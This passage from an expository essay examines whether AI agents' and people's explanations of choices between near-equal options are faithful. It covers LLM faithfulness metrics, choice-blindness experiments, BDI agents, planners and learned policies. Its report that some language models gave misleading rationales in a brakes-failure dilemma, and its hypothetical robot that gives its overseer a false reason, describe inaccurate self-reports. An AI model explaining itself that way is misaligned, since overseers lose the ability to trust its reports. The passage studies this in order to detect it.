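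An earlier test used only the top row, where the explanations mention 30 of the 50 influential changes, or 60%. A model could score 100% on that test by copying the whole question into every explanation. Copying earns no credit on the phi-CCT, because it does not distinguish the influential changes from the others.

The score also depends on how often the changes matter. If the model still mentions 60% of influential changes and 20% of the others, but only 50 changes in 1,000 are influential, the phi-CCT falls from 0.41 to 0.21. This is a practical problem when the changes are random word insertions. On one dataset that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of the model they examined. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by selecting equal numbers of influential and uninfluential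 changes. They also warn that their software detects a mention by looking for forms of the inserted word, so it misses paraphrases. If they inserted "incumbent" into the courier's instructions, "I kept my plan" would not count as mentioning it.

### Measuring whether the explanation helps someone predict

The second general measure turns the principle that Mayne and colleagues start from, that an explanation should help an observer predict the model, into a number. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a new question that differs in a detail or two. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The increase in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest increase that was possible:

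normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The explanations in effect removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A negative value means they made the predictor less accurate.

This measure rewards an explanation for giving a usable rule and doesn't rely on spotting a particular word, but the score depends on which new questions are chosen. If every new case is a near-tie, "I keep my route when the options are effectively equal" will help someone predict the reluctant robot perfectly well. The false part of the message shows up only when B is clearly faster, so the test needs cases on both sides of the threshold.

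Mayne and colleagues found a case of this kind in a dilemma about a car with failed brakes. Going straight would kill four men inside the car, and swerving would kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight. Both noted that the number of deaths was the same and said that a car should not actively swerve into people, which is close to the courier's message. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve.

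The researchers class both explanations as highly misleading. A preference for sparing women would account for all four choices, unlike the principle against swerving. But the study took only one answer from each model to each question. A model that tossed a fair coin both times would go straight on and then swerve a quarter of the time, and the researchers selected this example from thousands. Repeating the two questions would show whether the models were following a preference or picking arbitrarily.

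### When chance settles a tie

Both measures work poorly for picking, and for related reasons. Suppose the language-model courier has probabilities of 52% for "keep" and 48% for "switch", and the engineer adds an irrelevant word that doesn't change them. The runs with and without the word will still end in different actions with probability 2 × 0.52 × 0.48, or almost exactly one half. About half of all irrelevant words would therefore look influential, and the phi-CCT would penalise the model for not mentioning them.

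Siegel and colleagues, and later Cheah and colleagues, prevent these false alarms by setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. But if the deployed courier does draw at random, this setting also removes the true cause of its choice. It also makes small influences look large. A word that lowers the probability of "keep" from 52% to 49% flips the action every time and counts as fully influential, although in normal use it would change the probability by only three percentage points.

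The older version of the test handles this better. Siegel and Heess (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, correlate mentions with the size of the shift in the model's probabilities, so this word would count for 0.03 rather than 1. Siegel and colleagues found that the simpler phi-CCT predicts most of the variation in the older score, with an R² of 0.92, but that result covers ordinary classification questions, where most insertions barely moved the probabilities. The two versions should differ most on near-ties. But the older version needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models do not always provide.

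Simulatability fails in a different way. A predictor who knew everything about the 52% courier would do best by guessing "keep" every time, and would be right 52% of the time. If the predictor was right 50% of the time without an explanation, the highest possible normalised gain would be 0.02 / 0.50, or 4%. The explanation "it was close to a coin toss" would be true but would score almost nothing. Mayne and colleagues measured a milder form of this limit. Because the models' answers varied between runs, even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer could have reached a normalised gain of at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Those figures cover all their questions, most of which were not ties.

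They also report a dilemma with five deaths either way, in which GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen the first option "arbitrarily". Their method could not establish whether that explanation was faithful. They suggest asking the model again many times and comparing the distribution of its answers with what the explanation implies. A hundred runs would estimate how often the courier keeps A to within about ten percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish 52% from 50%, but easily precise enough to distinguish a coin toss from a tie rule, which should keep A every time.

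### Reasons that come true later

So far, a reason that an agent invents after acting has counted as a failure. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) defends the practice in people. According to Cushman, people who rationalise act first, then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopt them. For example, an infant who crawls up to a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, this belief doesn't explain why the infant pulled back, but it is true and will guide the child well. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

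The courier could do something similar. Suppose it stayed on A this morning because of list order and then made up the message about equal routes. If it stores the message and consults it in the afternoon, the rule it invented may cause it to keep its route in the next near-tie. The message would then be a true explanation of the afternoon's decision, even though it was false of the morning's.

This part of the argument seems correct, but the first explanation still gives an overseer a false account of why the morning's parcel was late. The stated reason becomes true of later decisions only if the robot stores the message and acts on it, and a language-model agent that starts each task with an empty context has no message to consult. The engineer can check by running the four tests on decisions before and after the message, and then deleting the stored copy. If the robot goes back to following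 list order, the message was at least part of the cause of its later choices.

Whether the robot should adopt its invented reason is a separate question, and Cushman's defence of rationalising is conditional. Cushman argues that rationalising helps people only because instincts, habits and social norms also drive their behaviour, and these contain useful information that people have never put into words. If actions came only from sound reasons or errors, rationalising would be counterproductive. For example, a person who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake gains nothing by deciding that the cookies must be in the living room.

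The possible causes of the courier robot's choice differ on this point. A bonus for familiar streets may reflect hundreds of trips on which those streets were rarely blocked, so a robot that noticed its habit and concluded that familiar streets are more reliable might learn something true. The order in which routes are listed contains no such information. If the robot chose A because it was listed first, then explained the choice by deciding that A must be the better road, it would form a belief about the city based only on formatting, and it would no longer treat the routes as equal the next time they were close. The message about equal routes is safer to adopt because it does not claim that A is better. Its value depends on whether a tie rule is good for the robot's work, regardless of how the robot acquired the rule.

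Cushman's critics doubt that rationalising improves even people's reasoning. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford questions how well established rationalisation is. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that it sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and that it mainly benefits people by making them more predictable, and so more attractive, as partners. Altay and Mercier (2020) think it serves people's reputations, and that it changes what they do because others hold them to what they have said.

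The last two replies suit the courier better than Cushman's own theory does. An overseer may not mind that a rule began as an excuse if the robot now follows it reliably. One way to achieve this is to reject any later action that breaks the rule, but that requires the message to include the threshold, which "effectively equal" leaves out.

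## Experiments on people who explain choices between equal options

Psychologists can test people's explanations of their choices by setting up a choice so that they know something about its cause, asking people for their reasons, and checking whether the reasons fit. They can't rerun the decision with one thing changed, as an engineer can with a robot, because a person will remember the first time. Several of the best-known experiments that used this method gave people identical or nearly equal options.

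### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe two studies they ran in shops while posing as consumer researchers. In one, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. In the other study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also chose the rightmost one far more often than chance would predict.

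The researchers found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with smells. They suggest that shoppers may look from left to right and hold off choosing early items in favour of later ones. If so, these people were following something like a tie rule that favoured the latest option instead of the incumbent, but none of them reported it.

Nisbett and Wilson give knit, sheerness and weave as examples of reasons that seem plausible for liking stockings. Such a reason could explain why someone liked the fourth pair, but not why they liked it more than the first, which had the same knit. So the study can show that a stated reason did not determine the choice, even though nobody is sure what did.

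The stocking experiment has weaknesses. The interviewers asked which pair was best, so anyone who thought the pairs were all the same had to find a difference or contradict the question. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And the four-to-one ratio shows that position influenced the group, but not which people it influenced, since some who took the rightmost pair would have taken that same pair in any position.

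Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who give a reason for a choice are usually judging what would plausibly lead to it, which an outsider can do equally well, rather than looking back at how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant and judge her in several ways. The readers then rated how far certain details, such as the applicant's good looks or a cup of coffee she had spilled, had influenced each judgement. Observers who never saw the file guessed how each detail would influence someone. For judgements of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For how much the readers liked the applicant, their reports correlated at −0.31, and the observers did about as badly.

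The readers' accuracy about intelligence was therefore no evidence that they had used introspection. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a report as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be particularly blind to the influence of position and order, because it seems outrageous that a nightgown's place in a row could affect its apparent quality. When one option is better, people can often name the real cause of their choice because it is also the plausible one. When the options are equal, something like position or chance has to determine the choice, and people rarely think of these as reasons, so their explanations are less likely to be right.

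Critics question how much the stocking study proves. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, hold that the study fails at least one of their criteria for research on unconscious influences. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might truthfully report comparing the pairs and finding the last one sheerest. The pair's position may have caused that impression, but the shopper never claimed to know the cause. This seems a fair defence of the shopper, but it doesn't help predict what the shopper would choose if the pairs were in a different order.

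### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving a false reason for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes every swap they claimed afterwards to have noticed.

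Most people gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. Independent raters judged these reasons to be as emotional, detailed and certain as the ones people gave for faces they had chosen. Some people cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say that they liked her dark hair. Of the people who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed that they would have noticed one.

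The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented it as a way to resume the work of Nisbett and Wilson, whose article almost everyone cited but no research programme had continued. Others have since tried similar swaps on language models.

Many of these choices were probably near-ties, because the researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness. They also found that how alike the two faces looked made no difference to how often people noticed. But someone can easily tell two faces apart and still have little preference between them.

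Because explanations of real and swapped choices are so similar, Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that people make up both. The ratings cannot establish this, since they measure only how the explanations sound.

People may also notice a swap and say nothing, as Moore and Haggard suggested in 2006. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this on a computer. Forty-one people chose between pairs of colour photographs, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 84%, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened more when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they objected.

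Ten participants never objected, yet they identified about as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. This weakens the claim that people do not know what they chose, but it does not make their explanations more faithful, because eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen.

A few people in this experiment gave explanations much like the courier robot's. One said of a swapped pair, "The pictures were very similar. It was a 50:50 decision", and later correctly identified that pair as swapped. This explanation fits either picture, so the swap cannot show whether it is false. It may well have been true of the original choice, but a person who had clearly preferred the other picture could have said the same thing to avoid an awkward conversation.

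Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, changed the interview instead. They gave 30 people the task with the faces. After two swaps, the interviewer asked the usual question about why they had chosen that picture. For another swap, the interviewer returned the picture face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the person recall the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what they had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided, but never asked "why". People eventually detected 80% of the swaps with this guided interview, against 33% of the others.

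The interviewer knew about the swaps, although the researchers say they checked that the interviewer gave no hints about the faces. A bigger problem is that anyone who has just spent half an hour describing a face is likely to notice when they turn over a picture of a different one. The experiment shows that people can recover which face they chose and much of what they did while choosing, but not that the smile they remember looking at settled the choice.

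### When the preference comes after the choice

People can also explain a choice by citing a preference they really have but formed only after choosing, so it wasn't the reason for the original choice. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate several household products, let each of them choose one of two products to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. Brehm proposed that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and that people reduce the discomfort by deciding it was less attractive than they had thought.

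Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, review a serious objection to this method by Chen and Risen. Suppose someone's liking for a toaster is always 6 and their liking for a radio is always 4. Ratings vary a little, and the first time both products happen to get a 5. When the person chooses between them, they take the toaster because they like it more. Their second ratings will on average be 6 and 4. The toaster has gained a point and the radio has lost one, as Brehm's theory predicts, but the choice only revealed a preference that the person already had and that didn't show up in the first ratings.

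The remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing, so that their choices cannot affect either set of ratings. If a gap still opens up between their ratings of the products they later take and the ones they later reject, erratic ratings must have produced it. Choosing has an effect only if the gap is larger in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second.

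Izuma and Murayama complained that researchers were still publishing studies that ignored the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later combined the results of experiments designed to avoid it in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* and found that a modest effect remained.

Card tricks also avoid the objection, because they let an experimenter decide which option a person believes they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found that accepting a swapped face influenced people's later choices and ratings. People had rejected that face the first time, so a preference they already had would have made them less likely to favour it later.

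People also favour an option just because they already have it. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser called this *status quo bias* and demonstrated it in 1988, mainly with questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, respondents had inherited money and had to decide how to invest it. Some read that the inheritance was in cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the investments on offer. People tended to choose an investment more often when much of the money was already in it.

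Comparing the two versions, like starting the courier on the other route, cannot distinguish a tie rule from a general reluctance to switch. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed the results with participants, most participants accepted that the bias existed but doubted that they had it themselves.

### Choices that do not matter and choices that are close

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues studied what happens in the brain just before people pick in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). In some trials, the 18 participants chose which of two charities should receive $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Participants took an average of 2.3 seconds when the choice mattered and 1.0 seconds when it didn't. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time, about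 chance, when it didn't.

Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a gradual build-up of electrical activity that often precedes a movement. The researchers found it before the arbitrary key presses but not before the deliberate choices. They think it reflects random fluctuations in the brain that set off a movement when they cross a threshold. If they are right, random fluctuations determine an arbitrary choice, and "no reason, I just pressed one" is a faithful explanation of it.

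The researchers' first analysis did not show whether the signal was missing from deliberate choices or only too small to detect. Measuring it against a later baseline gave moderate evidence that it was missing. They also tested whether the voltage fell steadily in the last second before the key press, which does not depend on the baseline. Across the group, it fell before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones, although 5 of the 18 people showed a significant fall before deliberate choices.

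Some of the $1,000 choices were between charities that the person had rated similarly. People took 2.5 seconds over these, compared with 2.1 seconds over the easy ones. They still followed their earlier ratings 83% of the time, and the researchers found no clear readiness potential here either. So people seem to settle a close choice with real consequences differently from a meaningless key press. Someone who calls such a decision "a toss-up" may be underestimating how much their preferences contributed.

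### When people report accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people often know a good deal about how they choose. The researchers recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices.

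The reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had considered only one attribute when choosing a home, which made their weights easy to report, but excluding these people still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82 for homes. The researchers described the task to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction of the correlation for homes was 0.44.

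The researchers also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each new participant all of one earlier person's choices and paid a bonus for accurately estimating that person's weights. These observers had lower correlations than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The people who had chosen must therefore have known something that observers could not see in the choices. Observers with a similar background to the person they were judging did no better than others, which makes it less likely that the people who had chosen were relying on private theories about their own tastes.

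The two sides studied different kinds of influence. In these studies, the attributes were in plain view, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. In the stocking study, the influence was position, which nobody had any reason to think about. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made a similar distinction in reply to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980. They argued that people can accurately report what they were attending to, particularly during a task or immediately afterwards. When asked about something they did not attend to, people have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

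People can also notice a cause without recognising its effect on them. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions, such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

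Asking people soon after they choose also helps less than one might expect. It limits forgetting but can't reveal influences they never noticed. Nisbett and Wilson thought delay would make reports less accurate, because people forget influences they were once aware of. But they asked most of their questions within minutes or even seconds, and still got wrong answers. In Petitmengin and colleagues' guided interviews, people could still recall which face they had chosen after up to 45 minutes.

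*People confabulate with high confidence* offers a different way to reconcile the findings, proposing that people have reasonable access to what drives their decisions in some cases, but confabulate confidently when the internal variables behind a decision are weak. We would expect such confabulation in choices between equal options, since the person has little reason to prefer either one.

Even someone who reports their weights perfectly may not know why they made a particular close choice. A tenant might correctly say that space and quiet matter equally to them, then choose between a slightly larger flat and one that is quieter by just enough to make up for it. Their weights explain why the flats seemed equal, but not why they chose the larger one. If they already lived in the larger flat, they could accurately report that the two seemed about equal, because they might remember comparing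 them. It would be harder for them to know that they stayed because they already lived there, since they would need to have noticed that influence.

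## Agents whose decision rules can be read or simulated

A tenant may stay in a flat because they already live there and never notice that this was the reason. With some artificial agents, an engineer can check the reason for a choice by reading the rule that produced it or by running the decision again in a simulator. The oldest family of such agents stores its data under the same headings people use to explain themselves.

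### From an event to an intention

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent stores beliefs, which are statements about the world; desires, which are usually goals; and intentions, which are the plans it has started to carry out. The design's concept of intention comes from Bratman. Programmers often write these agents in AgentSpeak, a language in which each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body of actions and further goals.

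Suppose the courier runs on AgentSpeak and has one plan for reaching the east door by route A and another for reaching it by route B. When an order arrives, the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes the event, a new goal of reaching the east door, from a queue.
2. It finds every plan with a matching trigger. Both plans match.
3. It checks each plan's condition against its beliefs. The plan for A requires road A to be open, and the plan for B requires road B to be open. Both roads are open, so both plans are *applicable*.
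4. A selection function takes one of the applicable plans.
5. That plan becomes an intention, and the program works through its steps while it keeps taking in new events.

The courier chooses its starting route in step 4. Whether it stays on that route depends on when it gives up an intention. In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described three policies for this. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops an intention that it believes has become impossible. An *open-minded* agent keeps an intention only while it remains one of the agent's goals. If road A closes, the blindly committed courier keeps trying to get through, while the single-minded one looks for another way. If the customer cancels the order, only the open-minded courier turns back.

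None of these policies compares A with B. When B becomes 24 seconds faster, all three couriers stay on A because A is still possible and still wanted. They would also stay if B were ten minutes faster, so "The routes are effectively equal" would be a false explanation of any courier's decision.

An agent needs time to reconsider its plan and compare the routes again. David Kinny and Georgeff measured the effect of reconsidering in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and vanish and an agent scores points by filling them. *Bold* agents finished their current plan before considering another, and *cautious* agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. As the world changed faster, bold agents wasted more effort on holes that had already vanished, and cautious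 agents overtook them. A designer might therefore make a courier bold for quiet streets, but if the courier has not looked at B since leaving the depot, it has no current estimate of B to support a claim that the routes are equal.

### Computing an explanation from a goal tree

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues compute explanations from a *goal tree*, a diagram of the ways an agent can reach a goal. At some nodes the agent has to do everything on the branches below, and at others, called OR nodes, it chooses one branch. Their example is Jo, a visiting academic who wants coffee. The kitchen machine is free but makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has a good machine in her office, which Jo can use only when Ann is there. A shop sells very good but expensive coffee.

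An explanation in this method is a set of desires, beliefs and *valuings*, where a valuing records that the agent preferred one option to another. The algorithm starts at the action being explained and works up the tree, collecting the goals the action served and the conditions that had to hold for the agent to reach it. For each option the agent did not take at an OR node, the algorithm adds the condition that failed if the option was unavailable, or a valuing that the agent preferred its chosen option if it was available.

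Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, applies this to an agent that fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The agent has money and could have used a colleague's card, but Ann is out. The question "Why did you get your own card?" produces six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
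- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Someone who asks about the card probably doesn't need to hear about Ann. Winikoff therefore extends the method to questions of the form "why X instead of F?", where F is the *foil*, the alternative the questioner has in mind. The algorithm finds the lowest node above both X and F, where the agent chose between them, and removes the factors that come from higher up. Both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so the algorithm removes that goal, along with Ann and the shop. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

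Winikoff tested how much this shortens explanations by generating 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and comparing the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten factors. This is encouraging for large programs, but the conditions in the trees were arbitrary labels, so the test measured only length.

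A short explanation can also omit the factor that matters. In another of Winikoff's examples, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. When asked why it did this instead of charging its battery, it answers only that it had not yet reached the station. The answer omits the low battery because that was equally a reason for the foil, charging.

### When no preference separates the options

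The algorithm infers valuings from the choice itself. At an ordinary OR node, it treats every available option that the agent did not take as less preferred. If the courier leaves the depot by A when both roads are open, the explanation will include "I preferred A to B", even if the agent valued them equally and a random draw decided. The algorithm can therefore report a preference that the agent never had, even though it reads the agent's actual program and sequence of actions. Petersen warned against this mistake of treating a pick as part of a ranking.

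An engineer can avoid this in Winikoff's notation by marking an OR node as one where the agent tries its options in a fixed order. The algorithm then reports no valuings there, only the failed conditions of options earlier in the order. But if A comes first, there are no earlier options, and the only answer to "why A instead of B?" is "road A was open". This is true, but road B was open too. The same decision therefore gets either a false explanation or an incomplete one, depending on how the engineer marked the node.

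The selection function settles such a choice. *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* (Padgham and Singh, 2013) points out that AgentSpeak does not specify how to choose among applicable plans, and that two other agent platforms, JACK and Goal, follow the order of the plans in the code. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, also considers plans in the order they appear and selects the first applicable one. According to Jason's documentation, programmers can change this by rewriting the selection function in Java.

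For a courier running on unmodified Jason, then, the faithful answer to "why did you set off along A and not B?" is "A was listed first". It is harder to say whether that was a good reason. Programmers can use the order to express a general preference, so A may come first because someone judged it the better road, but the order may also be arbitrary. The program would be identical in either case, so an engineer would have to ask the programmer or look for a comment in the code.

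Padgham and Singh propose giving each plan a number that depends on the situation. In their example, a plan to fly is normally worth 5 and a plan to take the train 3, but the train is worth 8 if the distance is under 500 km. An agent that takes the train for a 300 km trip can explain that the short distance raised the train's score to 8, above the flight's 5. Two flights with average airlines would both score 5, and the agent could truthfully report a tie, which a valuing cannot express. It would still need something else, such as list order, to choose between them.

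An engineer could instead write the tie rule into the plans. Suppose that each change in the courier's estimates triggers an event, and that the courier has two plans for it:

- If the other route is ahead by one minute or less, keep the current route.
- If the other route is ahead by more than one minute, switch.

With B ahead by 0.4 minutes, only the plan to keep the route is applicable, so list order has no effect. The lead of one minute or less is now a condition of that plan, so the explanation algorithm will include this threshold in the answer, as it would any other condition.

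Padgham and Singh warn about conditions that programmers add to steer the choice of plan. If a programmer forbids flights shorter than 500 km to favour the train, the agent can't fly those distances even when the train is full. The courier's plans carry a similar risk. If road A closes and the robot does not update its estimate for A, the recorded lead stays at 0.4 minutes and the robot may never switch.

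### Explaining from the log

A goal tree describes what an agent can do in general, but a robot may perform the same action at different times for different reasons. AgentSpeaX distinguishes these occasions with a time-stamped log. As the agent runs, it sends its beliefs, goals, selected plans and actions to a separate explainer program. When someone asks why the agent did something at a certain time, the explainer looks up the plans that were active then and the conditions that held when the agent selected them.

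The researchers tried this on a cleaning robot that picked up rubbish at step 2. The explanation included the robot's belief at step 1 that there was no rubbish at its location, its belief at step 2 that there was, and five goals it was pursuing. The researchers translated the robot's log into the explainer's format by hand, although they say the same information is available automatically.

AgentSpeaX's general definition also allows a preference between plans to come from "an explicit plan ordering in the plan library", which would permit the explanation "I preferred A" when A was only listed first. The version for Jason is stricter and reports a preference only if the program contains separate information about preferences. This version would leave the courier's choice of A unexplained, even though the explainer already stores each plan's position in the list and could easily report it.

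Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), also work from a log, but answer only contrastive questions. In their main example, a household robot goes to the fridge for a beer and then orders some online. Its owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. The method has four steps:

1. Find the plan that produced the order. Its condition is that the robot is at the fridge and no beer is available there.
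2. Find a plan that includes getting a beer from the fridge. If there are several, take the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the real plan.
3. List the conditions that this plan needs and the real one does not. Here, the relevant one is that beer is available in the fridge.
4. Search the log backwards for the event that last made the condition false. At the fridge, the robot deleted its belief that beer was available.

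The owner learns when and why the alternative became impossible, and can check the entry. Davies and Esfandiari tested the method on three small programs, including one for a car that turns left after a traffic warning. In each program, an event had ruled out the alternative, and the method found that event.

If both plans are applicable, as in a near-tie, the log contains no event that made the foil impossible, so step 4 finds nothing. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this, and say that the agent platform would have to record why it selected a plan, such as ordering, priority or another tie-breaking rule. This would take very little code. The selection function could write "applicable: A, B; took A; reason: first in list" each time it runs.

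Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, repeats the 2017 proposal that agents store their alternatives and reasons, and rejects plausible rationalisations as a substitute. For near-ties, the agent's log must also permit the entry "no option was better". If it required a reason favouring the chosen option, its designer would have to invent one for every tie.

### Planners and the cost of the alternative

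A BDI agent usually chooses among plans that a programmer wrote. A *planner* builds its own sequence of actions from a description of the starting point, the goal and the available actions. Because it can compare plans on a measure such as travel time, it can answer a contrastive question by testing the alternative. Benjamin Krarup and colleagues developed this approach in a 2021 article. They turn the question into a restriction, such as "the plan must use road B", run the planner again and compare the two plans. If the original plan uses road A and takes 12 minutes, and the best plan using B takes 15, the planner chose A to save three minutes.

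The comparison is informative even when it doesn't produce such a reason. If the planner always finds the cheapest plan, a restriction can never lower the cost. So if the engineer forces the courier onto B and the time falls from 12.0 minutes to 11.6, either the planner missed the best plan or it was not minimising time alone. If the costs are equal, the comparison shows that there was a tie, but not what broke it. Many planners keep unfinished plans in a queue sorted by estimated cost, and the choice between two with the same estimate can depend on which entered the queue first.

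Besides time, a planner may minimise change to the existing plan. Maria Fox and colleagues studied this as *plan stability* in 2006, and measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. Tewari includes the same idea in the planner's objective as a penalty for each changed action.

Suppose the courier adds 0.1 minutes to a route's total for each changed action, and switching to B changes ten. B's total is then 11.6 + 1.0 = 12.6 minutes, so the courier stays on A, at 12.0. It behaves like a courier that follows a tie rule with a one-minute threshold, and none of the four tests from the discussion of causes would distinguish the two. Their explanations should still differ. A courier using the tie rule should say that it counted the routes as equal and kept its existing plan. Under the stability objective, A is better by 0.6 minutes, and the courier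 should say, "B would save 0.4 minutes, but changing ten actions adds a penalty of 1.0."

An engineer can see the difference by reading the objective. A fifth test would also reveal it, by offering the courier a route C that takes as long as B but changes only two actions. Under the stability objective, C totals 11.6 + 0.2 = 11.8 minutes, so the courier with that objective switches to C, while the one with the tie rule stays on A.

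### Near-ties in learned policies

Many agents learn what to do by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*, and have no list of plans to read. Some of them calculate an *action value* for each action, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. The difference between the two highest values is the *action gap*, and a small gap is a natural definition of a near-tie. If the courier loses one point per minute, and its action values are −12.0 for keeping A and −11.6 for switching to B, the gap is 0.4.

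Amir-massoud Farahmand used the action gap in 2011 to explain why agents with inaccurate values often behave well. An error changes the agent's choice only if it is large enough to reverse the order of the top actions, so most errors do no harm when the gap is wide. This also complicates explanations, because an error may have determined the choice when the gap is narrow.

For example, the courier may have learned to overvalue familiar streets, and so valued keeping A at −11.5, which is 0.1 higher than the alternative. "My values for the two actions were nearly equal" would be an accurate report about the agent, but it would not mean that the routes were equal or explain why the courier stayed on A. It stayed because it valued A slightly more. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value has no tie rule of its own, so if the two values were exactly equal, the software would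 determine the choice. In NumPy, a Python library, the function that finds the position of the largest value returns the first one when several are equal, so the true explanation would again be list order.

The gap can also be small when the routes differ greatly. Suppose following A to the end takes 20 minutes, but the courier could turn off it at the next street and arrive in 11.9. The value of keeping A for now is calculated as if the courier will take that turning, so it is −11.9. Switching immediately is worth −11.6. The two actions are nearly equal at this corner, even though following A to the end would take over eight minutes longer than switching now. An agent that reported at every corner that the routes were effectively equal could be wrong each time.

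Training methods also affect the gap between the values an agent assigns to its best and second-best actions. Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016) designed learning rules that widen this gap without changing which action is best, so that errors in the estimated values are less likely to make the agent choose a worse action. An overseer who read the values of an agent trained this way would find fewer near-ties than there really were.

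Some methods need only a record of what the agent did. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes one that counts how often an agent moves from one situation to another, and measures its intention to do something as the probability that it will end up doing it. A high probability may mean that the agent strongly favours the outcome or only that the outcome is easy to reach, so Montese proposes comparing it with the highest probability the agent could achieve if it chose every action to reach that outcome. This should help to separate motivation from ease, but it would not distinguish a preference for A from a tie-breaking rule that selects A, because a courier that has always started on A will have the same record either way.

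### A language model that questions a simulator

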